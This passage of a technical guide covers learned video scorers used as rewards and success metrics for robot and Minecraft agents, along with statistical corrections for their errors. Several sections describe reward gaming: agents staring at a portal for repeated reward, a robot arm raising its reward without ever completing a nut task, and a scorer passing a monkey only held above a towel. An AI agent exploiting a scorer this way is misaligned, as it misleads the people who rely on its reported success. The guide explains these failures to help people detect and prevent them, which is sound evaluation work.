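Reversing a video is only a useful test for tasks with a direction, such as opening a drawer. Walking around a pond looks much the same backwards. Reversed footage can also show something physically impossible, such as a dropped bottle rising into the gripper, and that strangeness alone might lower its score. Scoring the reversed video against the opposite instruction as well helps with this problem. If a video of a drawer opening is reversed, its score for "close the drawer" should go up.

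The new instruction should nearly match the video. Changing "build a house" to "build a haunted house with a zombie inside" tests whether the scorer detects that the zombie is missing. An instruction like "milk a cow" is too easy, because there is no cow in the video.

The truncated video should end as late as possible, for instance while the monkey is still above the towel. The user should also check that the scorer's frames include the end of the original video. If they don't, both versions will get the same score regardless of how well the scorer judges.

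In Minecraft, a resource pack replaces the textures without changing the world, and a second recording can show a finished house from another side. Replaying an agent's actions is less reliable because animals may move differently the second time. Robot labs can film an episode with two cameras at once. A person should watch each new version to check that the evidence of success is still visible.

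The four probes should be used together, because a scorer that fails every video would get a perfect result on the first three if the user looked only at the edited videos, and one that passes every video would get a perfect result on the last.

Users may also want to check the scorer's training data, because a scorer could do well on a probe that uses an edit it trained on and still miss a real mistake. Robometer's training data includes partly reversed clips, and RoboReward's includes swapped instructions and shortened videos. A user can avoid this problem by deliberately filming a few near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside the handle.

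Thirty episodes per probe are enough to find a serious weakness but not to measure it precisely. If the scorer still passes 12 of 30 truncated videos, the true rate for such videos could be from about 25% to 58%.

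## What happens when agents are trained against the scorer

Probes test only for the scorer's mistakes that the user has already thought of. An agent in training tries thousands of behaviours and repeats the ones that score well, so it can find mistakes nobody thought to test for. *Gaming*, or reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the score without doing the task. It doesn't require any intention to cheat, because training makes all high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores high by mistake.

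### How training lowers a scorer's accuracy

Suppose an untrained agent attempts 1,000 episodes and succeeds in 10. The scorer passes all 10 successes and 20 of the failures. Its accuracy is 98%, but two thirds of the episodes it passes are failures.

Training then makes the passing behaviours more common. The table shows what happens when they become 10, 100 or 1,000 times as common relative to all other behaviours, assuming true and false passes grow equally fast.

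| Growth in passing behaviours | True success rate | Reported success rate | Scorer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 98% |
| 10 times | 8% | 24% | 84% |
| 100 times | 25% | 76% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 32% | 97% | 35% |

The scorer is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls because the agent now mostly produces the kind of episode the scorer gets wrong.

The true success rate still rises to almost a third, so a flawed reward can be better than none. But false passes are often easier to learn than true ones. Suppose a robot has to fit a nut onto a peg, and the scorer passes any episode that ends with the nut in the gripper. If the robot can hold the nut in 90% of attempts but fit it onto the peg in only 30%, holding the nut earns three times as much reward. Training will then favour holding the nut, and the true success rate may never rise.

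The average false-positive rate therefore poorly predicts how well a scorer will work as a reward. A scorer that has a 2% chance of passing any given failure gives the agent nothing to exploit, because every failure still earns far less on average than a success. It is much more dangerous for a scorer to always pass one kind of failure, even if that kind makes up only 2% of the failures in the test set.

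### Research on over-optimised rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

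One of their methods was simply to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The large model's score for the chosen answers then roughly followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the choice has moved the answers from what the language model usually writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and returns to 0 when $d$ is 5. The same rise and fall can occur when someone picks the highest-scoring of many recorded episodes without training an agent.

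Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models that do about equally well on ordinary text can disagree strongly about the output of a language model trained against one of them. Two scorers with the same test accuracy may therefore differ a lot in how well they work as rewards.

Both studies are about text. The evidence for video scorers is thinner and comes mostly from individual experiments.

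### Agents that stare at a portal

Fan and colleagues found that some of their Minecraft agents learned to stare at an object without moving closer or interacting with it. This happened on tasks with stationary targets, such as finding a nether portal, when the agents received MineCLIP's probability for the task as their reward at every step.

By a rough calculation, an agent gets more reward from staring at the portal than from walking through it. In these experiments, a reward counted 1% less for each step the agent had to wait for it. If a view of the portal earns 0.65 per step, staring at it forever is worth 0.65 / 0.01 = 65. If the agent instead walks through the portal after 50 steps and the reward then stops, the total is only about 26.

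MineCLIP correctly recognized the portal in view. The fault was in rewarding the agent repeatedly for the same view, and more testing on short clips would not have found it. The task wording probably contributed too, because the team wanted the agent to approach the portal and enter it, but the prompt was only "find a nether portal".

The team switched to DELTA, which rewards only changes in the probability. They report that it worked better for stationary targets but give no comparison figures for those tasks. An agent can still get the full DELTA reward by finding a good view of the portal and stopping there.

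### Rising reward without any success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a more severe case. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task, with a general vision-language model's yes-or-no verdicts as the only reward. The simulator recorded whether the arm had succeeded, but the agent never received that information. Over five training runs, the reward rose, but the agent never completed the task. The model often judged the task complete too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut.

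The team measured the model's errors on a similar task, in which a robot picks up a can and puts it in the right place. They cut three successful demonstrations short at every possible frame and asked the model whether each clip showed the completed task. It passed every clip that did and 26.1% of those that didn't. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 87%, which someone choosing a scorer might consider good enough.

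However, the false passes probably weren't spread evenly over the unfinished clips. If most of them came from moments when the robot was holding the can, a robot that ended every episode holding the can would pass far more than 26.1% of the time.

Stopping training early would have helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where quality rose before it fell, but not with the nut-assembly agent, because no earlier version of that agent could do the task.

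### Training a real robot

Lee and colleagues compared three sources of reward on a real robot arm: a person, their 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Each scored every episode at its end. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave a score from 1 to 5. The two tasks were putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling a drawer open, and neither model had extra training on them.

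The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
| Person | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |
| RoboReward | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |

RoboReward clearly helped. With so few trials, chance could explain the gap between RoboReward and the human reward on either task. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task, where the robot succeeded 10 times with RoboReward and twice with Gemini. The intervals also don't account for differences between training runs, and each figure appears to come from a single run.

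Gemini's poor result on the monkey task may be due to gaming. Gemini gave full marks to an episode in which the robot only held the monkey above the towel, and training on such scores would do little to teach the robot to let go. But a noisy reward can also keep a robot from learning. Gemini's scores for the final 20 trials would help distinguish the two explanations. Only two of those trials succeeded, so high scores would suggest gaming.

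Lee and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's accuracy on ordinary episodes predicts how well agents trained with it perform. They trained agents on three simulated tasks using different versions of a reward model, from the untrained base model to the finished one. The correlation between a version's accuracy and its agents' performance was 0.83. Accuracy on ordinary episodes is therefore worth measuring, but because some of the versions were very weak, this result is weaker evidence that accuracy helps in choosing between two good scorers.

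A reward model's accuracy may not carry over to other footage. RoboReward ranked first on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, but agents trained with it made no meaningful progress on four simulated tasks in Gumbsch and colleagues' tests. Domain shift may be the reason, since RoboReward learned from videos of real robots.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, agents learned almost as well from a model that predicted progress as from the simulator's own success signal, but much worse from a model that predicted only success or failure.

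### A case where the developers found no gaming

In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write code that draws physics animations. A vision-language model watched each animation and answered questions about it, such as whether a particle slows down as it spirals upwards, and its answers determined the reward. The share of animations that passed every question rose from 0% to 11.1%, and the team found no evidence of reward gaming.

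An increase of this size is hard to interpret. A judge that wrongly passed one failure in nine would give a success rate of about 11% even if no animation was right. The selected judge's verdicts differed from human labels on 12.2% of videos, about as often as two human annotators disagreed with each other. Some of those differences were presumably successes that the judge marked as failures, so its false-positive rate could be much lower or higher than 12%. The videos in that comparison also came from a different language model, which had not been trained on the judge's scores.

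### Circular evaluation in MineDojo

Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP both to reward agents during training on their four creative tasks and to judge the results, so the evaluation was circular. The agents also learned to copy stored high-scoring episodes, which was another way they could pick up MineCLIP's errors.

Some agents trained with the average-pooling version of MineCLIP, but the attention version scored all of them. Using a different version for scoring makes the evaluation only a little more independent, because both versions started from the same model and trained on the same clips, so they probably share many mistakes.

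The team also trained a single agent for all 12 tasks by having it copy successful episodes from earlier training. Its reported success rate was 99.1% at finding a portal, compared with 37.4% for the original agent, and 95.1% at finding an ocean, compared with 33.4%. No code can check success on these tasks, so the team presumably selected the episodes to copy using MineCLIP, which they also used to evaluate the resulting agent.

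The improvement may still be real. On sheep shearing, where the game records success, the same method raised the success rate from 12.1% to 73.5%. But it lowered the rate for hunting cows from 83.5% to 46.8%, so we can't assume it helped on every task.

In the human-labelled test, MineCLIP separated clear successes from failures on these four tasks, at a threshold based on the same 200 episodes per task, so it probably can recognise a hole or a carpet. But the test doesn't show how many of the trained agents' passes were real, because the team doesn't describe the failures in it as coming from agents that had trained on MineCLIP's scores.

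The team ran 600 test episodes of digging a hole with agents trained on the attention version, and MineCLIP scored about 550 of them as successes. Having someone watch 50 of those would have taken little effort and shown fairly well whether the 91.6% success rate was believable.

### Using a separate evaluator

The most reliable protection is to test the agent with something it hasn't trained against. In *VLAW*, a vision-language scorer selected successful episodes from videos generated by another model, and a robot policy learned to copy them. The policy then attempted each task 50 times in the real world, where success was judged by written criteria such as whether a stack of blocks stays upright. Its average success rate over five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds, compared with 75.2% for a policy that copied only its real successes. The scorer's mistakes could have made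 the training less effective but could not have inflated these figures.

If human judging is too expensive, a second scorer can test the agent instead. If the pass rate rises on the training scorer but not on the second, the agent is probably gaming the training scorer. If it rises on both, either the agent has improved or both scorers are wrong in the same way.

The second scorer becomes less useful if the team also uses it to choose agents or decide when to stop training, because the selected agents may then exploit its mistakes too.

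### Letting several models vote

A team can use several scorers during training, instead of holding one back for testing, and reward an episode only if they agree. If three scorers each wrongly pass 10% of failures and their mistakes are independent, a majority passes 2.8% of failures and all three pass 0.1%. If they make the same mistakes, all three still pass 10%.

In practice, the three scorers will usually share some of their errors. If 4% of failures pass all three scorers, training will favour those failures, so requiring all three to agree delays gaming without preventing it. This requirement also rejects some true successes. If each scorer independently passes 90% of true successes, only 73% pass all three.

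Eisenstein and colleagues found that training language models against a group of reward models reduced gaming. Groups whose models were pretrained separately worked better than groups whose models differed only in the final stage of training. Some gaming remained even then, because all the models in a group made similar mistakes. There is less evidence on how well voting works for video scorers, and running three large models on every episode takes about three times as much computation as running one.

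### Why scorers share errors

RoboReward, the *VLAW* scorer and the scorer in Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments are all based on Qwen3-VL. Further training can change their outputs, but a weakness in how Qwen3-VL processes video could affect all three.

Models can also pass on mistakes through training labels. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check their altered training examples, so RoboReward learned from examples that fit GPT-5 mini's judgement. This makes GPT-5 mini a poor choice for checking an agent trained on RoboReward's scores.

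The human-verified test set may not expose these shared mistakes, because the people who checked its labels could see GPT-5 mini's written reasoning. That may partly explain why GPT-5 mini came second in the test.

Scorers that share no training can still make the same error if they score the same video. From some angles, a monkey held just above a towel looks much like one lying on it. Any model could get this wrong, and so could a person watching the recording, so adding a second camera would help more than adding a second model.

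A user can measure how often two scorers make the same mistakes by running both on the same labelled failures. Suppose each scorer wrongly passes 10 out of 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly pass about one of the same failures. If they both pass the same eight, the second scorer adds very little protection. Ideally, the failures should come from an agent trained against one of the scorers, since those matter most.

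### Raising the threshold

*VLAW* first had its scorer answer yes or no. On 40 hand-labelled episodes, the scorer passed 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the episodes it passed were failures. *VLAW* then required a probability of more than 0.8 for "yes", and reports that this greatly reduced the number of false positives.

Eighteen failures are too few to show that the stricter threshold rarely passes failed episodes. Even if it had passed none of them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 15%. The stricter threshold also can't recover the seven successes that the scorer missed, and it will probably miss more. Missed successes matter little when selecting training examples, because the researchers could generate 500 episodes per task in each round and discard most of them. They would matter more in a metric, because each one lowers the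 reported success rate.

A strict threshold works best on an existing batch of episodes. When an agent trains against the scorer for a long time, it can learn to exceed a threshold of 0.8 just as it could learn to exceed 0.5. If gamed episodes score higher than real successes, raising the threshold removes the real successes first. *VLAW* ran only two rounds of selection, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work under longer training.

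### Tuning the prompt on demonstrations

To prevent the gaming they had seen, Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward, which rewrites the scorer's instruction before training starts. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some examples of wrong verdicts, and proposes a new instruction. The software tests it on clips cut from the demonstrations and keeps it if it increases

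$$\text{share of unfinished clips failed} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips passed}$$

The small weight on the second term makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising successes. On the can task, the original instruction scored 0.739 + 0.01, or 0.749. With the best new instruction, the model rejected every unfinished clip but accepted only 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of about 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject every clip would score 1.000, so the formula barely separates a good instruction from a useless one. To avoid getting stuck on a useless instruction, the team ran ten searches and kept the best result.

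A scorer that misses 31% of successes is acceptable as a training reward as long as it gives failures no reward, because successes still receive more reward on average. As a metric, however, the same scorer would show a true success rate of 60% as about 41%.

With the new instructions, success rates on the simulated tasks increased by up to 40%, and on one task the agents did almost as well as agents that received the simulator's true reward. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as agents rewarded by a hand-written success check. The agents on the robot also learned directly from demonstrations, which may have kept them close to the real task and made them less likely to game the scorer.

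The false-positive rate of 0% comes from the same three demonstrations the team used for tuning. Every unfinished clip came from an attempt that later succeeded, so the test included no dropped cans or other real failures. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instruction may overfit if the visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training.

Some of the new instructions are also hard for a person to check. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because of how it looked next to the gripper, and correcting this obvious mistake might make the scorer worse.

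### Adding human labels during training

Human labels collected before training can't cover behaviour the agent hasn't discovered yet. A team can pause training from time to time, have people judge some recent episodes, and compare their verdicts with the scorer's. If the scorer's pass rate keeps rising while the agent's success rate as judged by people stays flat, it is time to stop. The team can then add the false positives to the scorer's training data and resume training the agent with the improved scorer.

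The labels are most useful on episodes that the scorer has passed. In the example at the start of this section, the scorer passed 30 of 1,000 episodes, and 20 of those were false positives. The team would find all 20 by labeling the episodes that passed, but fewer than one on average by labeling 30 chosen at random.

*VLAW* is a limited example of training an agent against a fixed scorer. It trained the scorer on labelled attempts from the first round but did not update it in the second, when the robot was already behaving differently.

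They also found that recordings of the robot's own failures made their video generator more realistic. When they trained it only on expert demonstrations, it showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. After they added the robot's own attempts, it did so in 1 of 20. A scorer can't correct this kind of error, because it may judge the generated video correctly and still pass a behaviour that would fail in reality.

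Each new round of labels corrects only the scorer's mistakes that the agent has already found. After every update, the team also has to set a new threshold, rescore earlier agents and test the scorer on labelled episodes it hasn't trained on.

For short training runs on a real robot, having a person give all the rewards may be simplest. Lee and colleagues' runs lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so each run had at least 86 episodes. If someone is already there to reset the robot after every attempt, recording whether the attempt succeeded takes only a few more seconds.

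## Estimating a success rate from scores and a few human labels

Human labels can also correct a team's reported success rate. Suppose the team has scored 1,000 episodes and can pay people to label 100. The scorer's pass rate is precise but biased, and the few human labels give an unbiased but less precise estimate. Statisticians developed several ways to combine the two, mostly for surveys, medical tests and language-model judges, but the formulas also work for video scorers.

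### Correcting for known error rates

Statisticians call a scorer's recall on successes its *sensitivity*, $s$, and its recall on failures its *specificity*, $t$. In these terms, the average reported rate for a true success rate of $\theta$ is

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-t)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

If $s$ and $t$ are both 0.95 and the scorer reports 9.5%, the true rate is 0.045 / 0.9, or 5%.

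Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It fails when the denominator is 0. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that this happens when a test gives positive results equally often for people with and without the disease. When the denominator is close to 0, small errors in $p$, $s$ or $t$ cause large errors in the result.

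The formula can also give impossible answers. If the same scorer reported 3%, the corrected rate would be −2.2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language-model judge checked a transaction agent's work for defects. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so the corrected count was also zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

The team also has to estimate $s$ and $t$ from labelled episodes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. They also compare the correction with ignoring the scorer and reporting the success rate among the labelled episodes. For a scorer with equal sensitivity and specificity, their result implies that the correction can be more precise than the labels alone only if both are above about 0.85,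 however many episodes the scorer judges. At 0.95, it is more precise only for true success rates between about 6% and 94%. They tested seven judges on human votes about chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than the labels alone.

### When the error rates are out of date

The correction needs error rates that hold for the episodes the team is scoring now, and training an agent against the scorer can change those rates. Suppose training lowers the specificity from 0.95 to 0.80, while the sensitivity stays at 0.95 and the agent still succeeds in 5% of episodes. The scorer then passes 23.75% of episodes. Correcting this with the old specificity gives a success rate of 20.8%, about four times the true one.

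Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. If only the specificity has changed, the corrected rate is too high by

$$\frac{(1-\theta)(t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}})}{s + t_{\text{old}} - 1} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.15}{0.9} \approx 0.158$$

or about 16 percentage points.

Error rates can also differ between agents that never trained against the scorer. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-agent episodes that Lù and colleagues collected. In it, three language-model judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest third of episodes, but only 18–48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is, even after a correction based on average error rates. Longer episodes probably also involve harder tasks, so length itself may not be why the judges missed more successes.

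Correcting two agents' scores with the same pair of error rates can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate. The raw verdicts of two LLM judges each put it about 12 points behind, and correcting those verdicts with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 and 22 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero in both cases. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the first model.

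### Prediction-powered inference

A random sample of the current agent's own episodes avoids this problem. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the scorer's average and add the average difference between human and scorer on the labelled sample. (Survey statisticians know this as the difference estimator.) If $f$ is the scorer's verdict and $Y$ the human label, both 0 or 1, with $N$ scored and $n$ labelled episodes, the estimate is

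$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)$$

For the agent in the last example, suppose the scorer passes 238 of the 1,000 episodes. In the random sample of 100, it passes 24 and people pass 5. The estimated success rate is 23.8% + (5% − 24%), or 4.8%. This calculation doesn't require the scorer's sensitivity or specificity.

The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the scorer is. On average, the first term equals the scorer's pass rate $p$ and the second equals $\theta - p$, so they sum to $\theta$. This requires the labelled episodes to be a random sample from the same population as the scored episodes. The team also can't use those labels to train the scorer or set its threshold.

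If the scored and labelled episodes are separate, the variance of the estimate is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the scorer's verdicts and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences. The standard error is the square root of the total, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side.

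If a scorer is right on 95% of successes and 95% of failures, and the agent succeeds half the time, the scorer's verdicts have a variance of 0.25 and the differences between human labels and verdicts have a variance of 0.05. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 human labels, the variance of the estimated success rate is 0.25/1,000 + 0.05/100 = 0.00075. The standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 labels alone.

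For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the standard error is 2.4 points, slightly worse than the 2.2 for labels alone. Almost every episode is a failure, so the human labels vary little. Their variance is 0.0475 and that of the differences is 0.048, so replacing the labels with differences gains nothing. If the 100 labelled episodes are among the 1,000 scored ones, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, which is still no better than using labels alone.

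Labels from an old balanced test set would not correct the estimate here. In a set with 50 successes and 50 failures, this scorer's misses and false passes cancel on average, so the second term would be about 0 and the estimate would stay at 9.5%. The error-rate correction would correctly give 5% from the same labels if the error rates still held. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. A fresh random sample is safer if the agent may have changed.

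### Giving the scorer less weight

*PPI++* (2023) solves the problem with rare successes by adding a weight, $\lambda$. The estimate is now the human success rate in the labelled sample, adjusted for how typical the sample looks to the scorer:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

If people pass 7 of the 100 labelled episodes, and the scorer passes 12% of that sample but only 9.5% of all episodes, the sample probably has more than its share of successes. To correct for this, the 2.5-point difference between the scorer's pass rates is multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the human pass rate. A weight of 0.45 lowers the estimate from 7% to 5.9%. A weight of 0 leaves the scorer out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference.

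Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best weight. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\big[P(\text{success}\mid\text{pass}) - P(\text{success}\mid\text{fail})\big]$$

At a 5% success rate, half of the episodes that the 95% scorer passes are true successes, as are 0.3% of those it fails. The difference is about 0.50, and multiplying it by 1,000/1,100 gives a weight of 0.45. The weight is well below 1 mainly because only half of the passes are correct.

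The table uses their variance formulas to compare the methods for 1,000 scored episodes and a separate random sample of 100 labelled ones. The last row uses the error rates of the robot judge in *OSCAR*, for a robot with a reported success rate of 30%. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Sensitivity / specificity | True rate | Labels alone | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered | With best weight | Best weight |
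|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 5% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 / 0.80 | 5% | 2.2 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.66 / 0.90 | 36% | 4.8 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.56 |

With the best weight, the scorer never makes the estimate worse than one from labels alone, but it may not help much. It makes the 100 labels as informative as about 380 in the first row but only about 115 in the third, so a team might reasonably skip the scorer there.

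The team also has to estimate the weight, and can do so only roughly from 100 labels with about five successes. The success-rate estimate is exactly unbiased only if the choice of weight doesn't depend on the labels it is applied to. The team can therefore take the weight from an earlier round of labelling, since a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

When the estimated success rate is near 0%, a symmetric confidence interval can extend below 0%. Chen, Lu and colleagues calculate intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0% and 100%. For an estimate of 5% with a standard error of 1.7 points, this gives a 95% interval of 2.6% to 9.5%, instead of 1.7% to 8.3%.

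They also tested the methods on human votes about pairs of chatbot answers, with about 40 to 50 labels at a time. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with weighting, 35 to 44 without it, and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction. By the usual formula, that many labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so these rather inaccurate judges apparently added little precision.

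The weighted method also works with graded scores. If a scorer rates episodes from 1 to 5, the team can replace each rating with the success rate that human raters found among episodes with that rating.

### Choosing which episodes to label

In a random sample of 100 episodes from a weak agent, the scorer marks about 90 as failures, nearly all of them correctly. Ameur and colleagues recommend labelling more of the episodes whose outcome is less certain. If $m$ is the probability of success given the scorer's verdict, the best labelling rate is proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. For the 95% scorer and an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, this square root is 0.5 for passed episodes and 0.05 for failed ones, so the team would label about 50 of the 95 passed episodes and 50 of the 905 failed ones.

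The two groups must now be averaged separately. If labelers find 25 successes among the 50 passed episodes and none among the 50 failed ones, the estimate is 9.5% × 0.5 + 90.5% × 0, or about 4.8%. Counting 25 successes among 100 labels would give 25%. The standard error falls to about 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for a random sample with the best weight.

That figure is a little optimistic, because it depends on very rare misses. A single success among the 50 failed episodes would raise the estimate by 1.8 points. Even if there are none, up to about 6% of all failed episodes could be successes, which would add up to about 5 points. A cautious team would report an interval that allows for this.

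The team should also decide in advance how many episodes to label, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single look. It is not valid if the team keeps labelling until the interval looks narrow enough or excludes a rival's result. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations and recalculated the interval after every episode, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the evaluations. They also give wider intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them, and these contained the true rate at every look in 99.5% of evaluations.

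To compare two agents, the team needs labels for both. If each estimated success rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Two agents that succeed about 5% of the time would therefore have to differ by almost 5 points for the gap to be clear.

### A test on real robots

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to evaluate robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their automatic scores came from a simulator instead of a video scorer, but the calculation is the same. They had trained one robot to put a tomato on a plate and wanted to know how well it handled about 120 other objects. People gave each real attempt partial credit from 0 to 1, and the simulator scored simulated attempts with the same objects.

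With 60 objects tested on the real robot, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. The team would have needed about a third more real tests to get the same width without the simulator, so simulation reduced real-robot testing by roughly 25%. The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72. For a second robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

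When the team tested the second policy only from easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. A pilot sample of paired scores can therefore show whether scoring thousands more episodes is worthwhile.

For evaluating a real robot, a video scorer saves less work than a simulator, because the robot still has to perform every episode. The method is more useful in Minecraft, where agents can play thousands of episodes unattended, or for recordings that a lab already has.

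The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that evaluations on generated videos inherit the errors of both the video model and the judge. Comparing the judge's verdict on each generated video with the human label of the matching real trial would correct for both. *X4Val* (2026) describes a related robot-validation method that can use other data even without matched pairs.

### What to report

Readers can only judge a success rate if they know how the team produced it. The following details cover the main ways in which a learned metric can mislead:

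| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Scorer | The model, its exact version and any further training |
| Prompts | The full task wording, rubric and any negative prompts |
| Threshold | Its value, the episodes used to set it, and how scores from different moments become one verdict |
| Frames | How many, how far apart, and from which cameras |
| Human labels | Which episodes people labelled, how the team selected them, who the raters were, their instructions, how often they agreed, and how many episodes were unclear |
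| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with the number of labels behind them |
| Estimate | The raw pass rate, the corrected rate, the method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels |
| Use in training | Whether the agent trained on the scorer's output, and whether the team used the scorer to select demonstrations, agents or stopping points |

Fiedler adds that a team whose scorer has low accuracy, or accuracy that differs between agents, should weaken its claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable result. Publishing the individual verdicts lets others try a different threshold or correction. Chen, for example, released 20,628 predictions along with the robot judge RoboJev.

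For the weak agent in this section, the main result could read: "The scorer passed 9.5% of 1,000 episodes. After correction with 100 randomly selected human labels, we estimate a success rate of 5% (95% interval 2.6–9.5%). The agent did not train on this scorer, and we did not use it to choose the agent."
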